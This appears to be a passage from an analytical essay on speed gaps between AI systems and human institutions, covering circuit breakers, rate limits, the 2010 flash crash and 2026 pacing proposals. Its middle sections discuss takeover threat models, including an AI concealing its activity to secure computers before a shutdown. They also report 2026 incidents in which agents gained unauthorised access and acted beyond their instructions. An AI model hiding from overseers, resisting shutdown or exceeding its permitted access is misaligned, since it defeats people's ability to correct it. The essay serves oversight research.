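Critch's figure of 10 million appears to come from dividing a processor's billion cycles a second by the roughly 100 times a second that a brain cell can fire. But one cycle does far less than a thought. Brain cells work in parallel, so a processor may need a great many cycles to match one round of their firing. *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a more cautious calculation in which an AI on chips 10 million times faster would still think 100 times as fast as the brain, even if its software were 100,000 times worse at dividing up its work.

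To see what this means for a whole loop, suppose an AI's chips are a million times as fast as brain cells. In one case it also thinks a million times as fast as a person. In the other it divides its work 10,000 times less efficiently than the brain, and thinks only 100 times as fast. The other assumptions are:

- **Thinking.** A person needs 10 hours of thought to find and repair a fault in a program.
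- **Testing.** Everyone's repair must pass a software test that takes 60 seconds on the same computer.
- **Approval.** An institution has one person do the work, but adds 20 days of waiting for meetings and signatures.
- **Physical step.** A second task also needs a laboratory culture, which takes 72 hours to grow.
- **Quality.** Everyone succeeds at the first attempt and meets the same standard.

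| | AI thinks 100 times as fast | AI thinks a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI's loop time, digital task | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
| Speed ratio to a person | 86 | 600 |
| Speed ratio to an institution | 4,200 | 29,400 |
| AI's loop time, task with a culture | 72.1 hours | 72.0 hours |
| Speed ratio to a person | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Speed ratio to an institution | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Because the test takes a minute, no chip could make the AI more than about 600 times as fast as a person on the digital task (an instance of Amdahl's law). On the task with the culture, the limit is 1.14 times. Most of the institution's disadvantage in both tasks comes from waiting, which faster approvals would remove without any change to the AI.

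#### The physical bottleneck

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence could solve problems such as ageing by thought alone. He objects that researchers also have to run experiments, and that faster thinking doesn't make living cells grow or age faster. Building factories and crossing oceans by ship also take time, however quickly someone plans them.

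Sandberg (2018) explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* why the outside world limits how quickly a very fast computer can act. Large machines respond slowly, and for many the delay grows with size. A robot arm might take a tenth of a second to start moving, during which a processor completes 100 million cycles. Moving the arm 100 times as fast would take about 10,000 times the energy. Fast sensors also receive less light or sound in each sample, so their signals are weaker and noisier.

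Distance also delays fast AI systems. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so sending a message halfway round the world and getting a reply takes about a fifth of a second. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience that as a wait of more than two days. If it had parts on several continents, it would face some of the coordination delays that slow institutions.

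Physical delays also limit how far AI could speed itself up. Suppose an AI takes two years to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. The successor designs the next one in a year, that one takes six months, and so on. The total design time never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. But if each generation also has to wait three months for new chips, ten generations take about six and a half years, and each later one adds at least three months. Improvements that need only new software would avoid this wait.

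Defenders of the argument reply that a better thinker might need fewer experiments. If a person needs 20 rounds of the laboratory task above and the AI needs four, the AI's speed advantage rises from a factor of 1.14 to 5.7. The AI could also run many experiments at once or replace some with simulations, although the accuracy of a simulation is limited by the data behind it. Finally, it could hold a thousand conversations at the same time and hire people to do physical work, which would let it get more done even if no single task finished sooner.

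Some dangerous actions, such as breaking into computers, moving money or copying itself, would require no physical step from an AI. The physical bottleneck is a good objection to the claim that an AI could cover the Earth with factories within weeks, but it does little to rule out these other actions.

#### Evidence on premise 1

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support premise 1 for digital work, but the speed advantages are far smaller than those in the thought experiments. The agents timed against freelancers were about 8.5 times as fast on tasks that both completed, not counting time spent checking the work. The gain in translating Bun was larger, but it may have come mostly from running many copies at once.

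The speed gap with institutions can be much wider, as OpenAI's slow response to the Hugging Face attack suggests. However, the incident is not a fair measure of relative speed because the agents and OpenAI were doing different tasks.

AI has less of an advantage when it must follow events in the physical world. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) reports that no method available at the time could compress a billion bits of video, sound and other sensor data in real time into a form that a model could use. An AI that can't keep up with its sensors observes slowly, even if it reasons quickly. This evidence, from July 2025, counts against premise 1 more for robots than for agents that read text.

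### Acting before the correction arrives

A small gain in speed can matter a great deal at a threshold, as with the gun crew and the enemy's shells. Sandberg cites Japan's earthquake warning system, which can stop trains before the wave reaches them. He adds that in financial markets, an agent that reacts faster than the others may take everything. Premise 2 is most plausible in contests like these, where the first move settles the outcome.

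Speed can be a disadvantage for an agent that has misunderstood the situation. If an agent acts once a second but receives new information once a day, it takes 86,400 actions based on the same information. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may not be better, because they may be based on little data. An AI trying to hide from its developers might misjudge which of its actions they monitor and give itself away within minutes.

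This objection gives a reason to expect that some fast systems will defeat themselves, but it offers less reassurance about the damage they could do first. An agent that works with software can also correct its picture of the situation within seconds, perhaps faster than its opponent can.

Institutions also control things that an AI system depends on. A power company can cut off a data centre, a bank can freeze an account, and a court can order a company to hand over its computers. Such measures may take days or years to arrange, but thinking faster doesn't help a program once its power is cut. If a system needs 30 days to secure enough computers to survive a shutdown, and the authorities need 10 days to notice and cut the power, they will stop it 20 days before it is ready, even though it thinks much faster than they do.

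There are two main replies. First, concealment can cancel the authorities' lead. If the system hides its activity for an extra 25 days, the authorities need 35 days and act too late. Second, using a power of this kind may come to do too much harm. In Critch's story, governments still have armies and laws, but people need what the automated companies produce. A government today could face a milder version of this problem if the data centre it wanted to shut down also ran hospital records and payments.

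The 2026 incidents support part of premise 2. At Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, people could still make corrections, but they did so well after the agents had gained access.

Known incidents are a biased sample because they exclude systems that have escaped notice. For this premise, the monitoring weakness that METR and Redwood Research reported is more worrying than a further increase in speed, because an institution can take indefinitely long to respond to a hidden action.

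### Keeping up without giving up decisions

An institution can respond quickly if it has decided in advance what to do. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as any individual could. The company may have spent months or years working out its procedures and arranging for someone to be there, but none of that time delays the response. Similarly, a developer could give its night staff standing authority to stop any AI run that trips an alarm.

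Preparation works only for events that someone has foreseen, at least in outline. Staff who know what to do when an agent reaches the internet may not know what to do when it persuades a customer to act on its behalf. The counterargument is that an institution can pause a system before understanding what happened, much as it can ground an aircraft, as long as the disruption from a false alarm is tolerable.

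Premise 3 also doesn't define what counts as giving decisions to AI. Japan's warning system stops trains without waiting for a person, but it has a narrow task and people chose its rules. An institution that automates such a decision gives up less control than one that lets an AI choose its policy. The premise is most convincing for complicated decisions, where a simple rule would often be wrong and people need time to understand the case.

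Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a correction either. In another of Critch's scenarios, two countries watch each other for signs of attack, and one country's system malfunctions. A catastrophic war follows whether the machine retaliates automatically or a person does so under orders to trust the warning, because the person delays the retaliation without independently judging whether the warning is correct.

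#### Defenders with AI

Defenders will have AI systems of their own. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that if progress is gradual, people will already have systems almost as capable as the newest one when it arrives. The newest system would then have a modest advantage over humanity and the earlier systems combined.

When abilities grow exponentially, the leader's percentage lead widens only if it grows at a faster rate than the others. If two sides both double their abilities every six months, a 10% lead remains a 10% lead. If the leader doubles every four months instead, it is more than four times as capable as the other side after two years. So this defence depends on whether the newest system improves faster than everything else, as it might if it could direct its own development.

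The defenders may also be unable to use their AI as freely as the attacker uses its own. In the discussion under *Continuity Assumptions*, one commenter pointed out that laws and social norms would constrain people working with AI, but not an AI outside their control. People would also hesitate to trust their own systems. For example, an army might refuse to let an AI examine the software that protects its nuclear weapons, even if this would help the AI find flaws in it.

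The same commenter argued that defenders would have to prevent many kinds of attack, including plagues, power cuts and the takeover of military equipment. If there were five such dangers and each defence had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 59%. This calculation overstates the danger if society can survive one failure, which the commenter thought likely in most cases, but understates it if one flaw in the defenders' AI could weaken several defences at once.

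If defenders rely on AI to keep up, they may also confirm premise 3. In the version of Critch's story in which the banks automate themselves, they can process the companies' payments again, but people are less involved than before. The defence keeps people in control only if they can still correct the defending AI.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's staff acted within hours of the alerts in July and September and made the decisions themselves, which is modest evidence against premise 3. The slow progress of the AI Act and the months-long Medicare case support the premise in cases where several institutions have to share evidence or agree.

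### What the systems are trying to do

A system's speed does not indicate its aims. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far faster than any person but poses no threat. An AI that thought a million times faster than its users, did what they wanted and stopped when they asked would make correction easier, because it could help them find its mistakes.

This objection is sound against anyone who treats the slow-motion film as a complete argument. It doesn't refute the argument with premise 4 included, because that premise makes a separate claim about aims, which need only be true of some systems. Speed then affects how much a bad aim matters. Sandberg uses the term "ethical gaps" for differences in speed between computation and the human world that make it hard to set a system's goals. If a company tells a fast trading program to maximise profit but forgets to tell it to obey the law, the program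 may break the law thousands of times before anyone rewrites the instruction.

Critics of Critch's company scenario question whether competition would favour bad aims. They argue that an automated company that served its owners faithfully could produce and invest as efficiently as its rivals, then give its owners the proceeds. Competition would determine how much the company invested, but not how its owners eventually used the wealth. Critch answers that organisations with no purpose beyond acquiring more resources tend to beat those that also value something else, such as people's relationships with their children.

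The disagreement is about whether caring about people costs a company anything while it competes. If it can postpone all spending on its owners until it has grown, it loses nothing to its rivals. If it has to keep the air clean and the water drinkable while it grows, it may pay costs that a less scrupulous rival avoids, unless the law makes both pay.

The incidents of 2026 support a modest form of premise 4, since OpenAI's agents did things that nobody there had asked for and that people wanted to correct. But an agent can take a forbidden shortcut to finish its task without having a lasting aim of its own or wanting to avoid correction.

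## Ways to speed up institutions or slow down machines

People can improve their chances of correcting an AI system in time by shortening the institution's OODA loop, lengthening the machine's, or limiting how much the machine can do in each loop.

| Remedy | What it changes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faster incident reports | The institution's observation time | Minor reports bury the serious ones |
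| AI that monitors and interprets | Observation and orientation time | People rely on a monitor that makes mistakes they can't see |
| Standing emergency authority | Decision time | Officials misuse the power |
| Decisions agreed in advance | Decision time, which falls almost to zero | The event doesn't fit the agreed condition |
| Circuit breakers | Stop the machine's loop at a set limit | The harm stays below the limit or moves elsewhere |
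| Rate limits | Actions the machine can take per hour | Many machines each stay within the limit |
| Staged release | How many people one fault can reach | A small trial misses rare faults |
| Agreed limits on pace | How quickly new models become more capable | A rival doesn't comply |

### Shortening the institution's loop

A 72-hour reporting limit, like the one in European data protection law, would have cut at least 26 days from the loop of about 88 days in the Medicare case. It would not have helped OpenAI discover its agent's access sooner, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Short deadlines also produce more wrong or trivial reports, and an agency with 500 of them may take longer to reach an important one.

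AI can help people notice problems because it can read far more records than they can. Monitoring software raised the alerts that led OpenAI to stop its agents in July and September, although the July alert came eight days after the break-in began. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor flags all 10 along with one in every thousand harmless actions. The monitor then produces about 1,010 alerts a day. At 10 minutes each, checking them takes 21 people working eight-hour days.

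If a second AI dismissed 90% of the false alarms, two or three people could review the rest. But the company would depend on that AI not to dismiss a real alarm. If the staff accept its judgments without looking at the evidence, the loop gets shorter only because nobody is reviewing anything. A company can test for this by planting harmful actions among the alerts and counting how many its staff catch.

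Standing emergency authority removes the wait for a meeting. In the earlier example of a board that meets every 30 days, letting one director act between meetings would cut the mean loop time from 23 days to 8. But the director might make a mistake or use the power for some other purpose. A narrow power that expires limits the damage. If a regulator could stop a training run for 72 hours and needed a court's approval to extend the stop, a mistake would delay the developer by three days. An official could still extract favours from a company by threatening to use the power.

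With an advance trigger, people decide how to respond before an event happens, as with White's confidence thresholds for weapons. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek news report, an agreement to slow AI development would have to specify what sets off the slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the restrictions end. For instance, a developer might promise to stop training if a model copies itself to an outside computer, and to resume once an independent evaluator has tested a fix. Like other prepared responses, a trigger works only for events that someone has foreseen. A company that writes its own trigger can usually rewrite it, and will be most tempted to when stopping would be expensive.

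### Faster government and better government

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Some people go further and expect that slow governments will soon either fail to prevent a catastrophe or lose power to faster ones. They point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when a US programme sped up vaccine development while the drug regulator was slow to allow tests.

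Opponents reply that a fast government is no more likely to be right than a slow one, and may be less likely. A dictator can act quickly because nobody can refuse him, which also lets him carry out foolish ideas. Advocates of speed answer that any response is often better than none.

Whether institutions should decide faster depends on how much a mistake would cost. If a problem does $1 billion of damage a month, deciding in one month instead of six saves $5 billion. If deciding faster also raises the chance of a serious mistake from 10% to 40%, it is better only when such a mistake costs less than about $17 billion. The case for speed is therefore strongest for measures that a government can reverse, such as grounding an aircraft.

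### The crash of 6 May 2010

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts a fast process when it crosses a preset limit. Its best-documented success came during the flash crash that White cites as a warning. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the crash for nearly five months, and several accounts draw on their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

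The crash began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) recounts in *Crash Cart* that one firm then used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth over $4 billion. The firm wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already held.

The program entered sell orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, because it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth without any new buyers. A program with this rule then sells faster.

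The firm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., according to the report as described in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Slides from SEC (2010) staff show the S&P 500 index down 1.78% at 2 p.m., down 4.35% at 2.40 and down 8.58% between 2.45 and 2.47. The index lost about as much in the few minutes after 2.40 as it had all day until then.

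At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FIA, a futures industry trade body, explains that this "stop logic" is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. During the pause, the exchange accepts new orders, which it can match with the waiting sales. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

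When trading resumed, the price was about 1056.50. It reached 1097 within three minutes, a rise of nearly 4%, according to CME Group's testimony. The pause did not stop the program that had set off the crash, which kept selling until 2.51 p.m., but prices rose because buyers had returned.

The fall stopped within seconds of the pause, which is good evidence that the pause helped. But nobody can know what prices would have done without it, and the exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard. The pause also covered only one market. A second crisis began in the trading of individual shares at 2.45, and some shares sold for a penny through "stub quotes", token offers to buy at absurd prices that nobody expected to pay.

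A rule for halting the whole stock market already existed, but the Dow Jones average fell by a little over 9%, which was not enough to trigger it. The rule required a fall of at least 10%, or a larger one after 2.30 p.m.

### The rules that followed

In the months after the crash, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for single shares that moved too sharply, and banned stub quotes. A later system, limit up–limit down, blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price. Exchanges changed the market-wide rule in 2012, and it now halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The two shorter halts apply only before 3.25 p.m.

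The new market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the index had fallen by more than 7% one second after the market opened. Unlike in 2010, prices often kept falling after the halt. The index closed below the level at which trading had stopped on three of the four days, and it ended 16 March down 12%. A pause can give missing buyers time to return, but bad news is still a reason to sell when trading resumes. An advisory committee had anticipated this problem after the 2010 crash. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that its members thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

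The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), in which exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the reviewers had helped to write and operate the rules they were judging. The report also rejected a lower trigger of 5%, because triggers that were too low had caused the industry trouble before.

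### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of faulty software. According to SEC (2013), Knight had left an unused, defective function in the program that sent its orders to exchanges. An incorrect update activated that function, and the program could no longer detect when an order had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes.

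Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that identified an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how, once trading began, Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. The firm's risk-monitoring tool couldn't stop the orders.

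The program sent an average of about 1,500 orders a second. At that rate, a limit of 10,000 orders would have stopped it after about seven seconds. The technicians could then have searched for the fault while the program was stopped.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required firms like Knight to have automatic controls. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and paid $12 million. The rule evidently did not ensure that the controls existed, and the SEC found out only after the failure.

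### What carries over to AI agents

Every E-Mini order passes through the exchange's computers, so the exchange can stop them all at once. Nobody has that control over AI agents. For example, if a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can keep running it. Even in finance, the 2010 pause left other markets open, which is why the present rule stops trading in shares and share options on every exchange together.

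Knight Capital is the closer comparison for an AI company, because the company controls its own agents much as Knight controlled its trading program. The company can set a limit that automatically stops its agents, so nobody has to diagnose the fault first. Choosing the limit is harder than in finance, where a price sums up the state of the market every second. A developer would have to count events such as passwords read, files deleted or messages sent to new addresses. An agent that does its damage slowly might never reach the limit, and an agent can leak an important password in a single action.

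The pause also has to last long enough for someone to use it. Five seconds were enough in 2010 because many traders were ready to buy, some of them using their own programs. Investigators who need five hours to understand what an AI agent was doing gain nothing from a five-second pause. But if the agents stay stopped until a person restarts them, a fleet of 1,000 loses 5,000 agent-hours to each false alarm that takes five hours to investigate. Stopping an agent can also do harm, for example when it is halfway through moving a hospital's records, so developers need to build in points where it can stop safely.

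Exchanges rehearse their halts, and AI companies could do the same fairly easily. The systems that distribute US share prices run tests four times a year. While preparing for one in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening after a day-long halt, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group. They fixed the mismatch before they had to use the plans. Such rehearsals matter because switches can fail, as the one at OpenAI did on 20 September 2026.

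### Rate limits and staged release

A rate limit lets the machine continue but caps how much it can do in a given time. The most harm it can do before people respond is the limit multiplied by their loop time. If an agent can pay out at most $500 an hour and its owners take three days to respond to a fault, they can lose at most $36,000, and halving either the limit or the response time would halve that maximum.

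The limit slows the agent even when it has a good reason to work faster. It also has to cover agents as a group, because 100 agents with the same individual limit could together lose $3.6 million in those three days.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users, watches what happens and then expands access. This works better for catching common faults than rare ones. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a trial of 30,000 has a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Staged release also delays access for everyone else, including people who need the model to defend themselves against attackers.

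Elon Musk, who heads xAI, thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

### Agreeing on a slower pace

In the earlier example, a dangerous ability doubled every four months, so an alarm raised at a quarter of the dangerous level came only eight months before the danger. The legislature needed 21 months. Developers could give it that time by slowing progress until the ability doubled only every ten and a half months. Alternatively, they could raise the alarm at about a 38th of the dangerous level, but an alarm that early might often be false.

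In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down on its own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it doesn't call for a pause.

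The signatories differ on what should follow. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google fears deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

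In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks "has time to keep up". He also acknowledged what delay can cost, noting that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* sets out his three steps:

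- **Evaluators inside companies.** Independent evaluators would get access like an employee's to every leading developer.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree limits on the rate of progress, with a waiver from competition law, which normally forbids rivals to make such agreements.
- **Coordination with China.** This would have four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

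Only the last two steps could directly slow the machines. The evaluators would mainly shorten the time institutions take to observe, and Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China.

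### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with four layers, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and appoint a board committee to oversee the rest. The signatories added that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

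The accord addresses observation more than pace. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may improve its models, sets a deadline for fixing a problem or names a condition for stopping. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) criticised the accord in November over who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so it could gain from stricter standards for auditors.

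The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, about three months after signing, they are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* had also set out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

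### The case against pacing

Some opponents, such as Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agree that an unrestrained race is likely to end badly but doubt that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf observes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. His objection supports government regulation more than it supports keeping the present speed.

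The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also objects to regulation, because large companies can bear the burden and new ones can't. A government could exempt small developers by applying the rules only above a certain amount of computing, as the EU's AI Act does for its strictest duties. But a newcomer would still face the full burden just as it began to catch up.

Others doubt that rivals would hold back. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls the Asilomar conference of 1975, which helped keep research on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of knowledge of the risks. It argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 MAX under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Even a developer that wants to be careful would lose a six-month lead if it paused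 for six months while a rival continued.

A model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, treats the choice between racing and pausing as a game between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. According to the model, the laggard stops racing in this last case if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If that is right, sharing evidence of incidents with China may do more to bring about an agreement than the export controls Amodei favours, though a two-player model leaves out the many companies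 on each side.

The same article's most practical objection is that nobody can yet measure the pace from outside. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. A data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, but only if the company and its country let them in.
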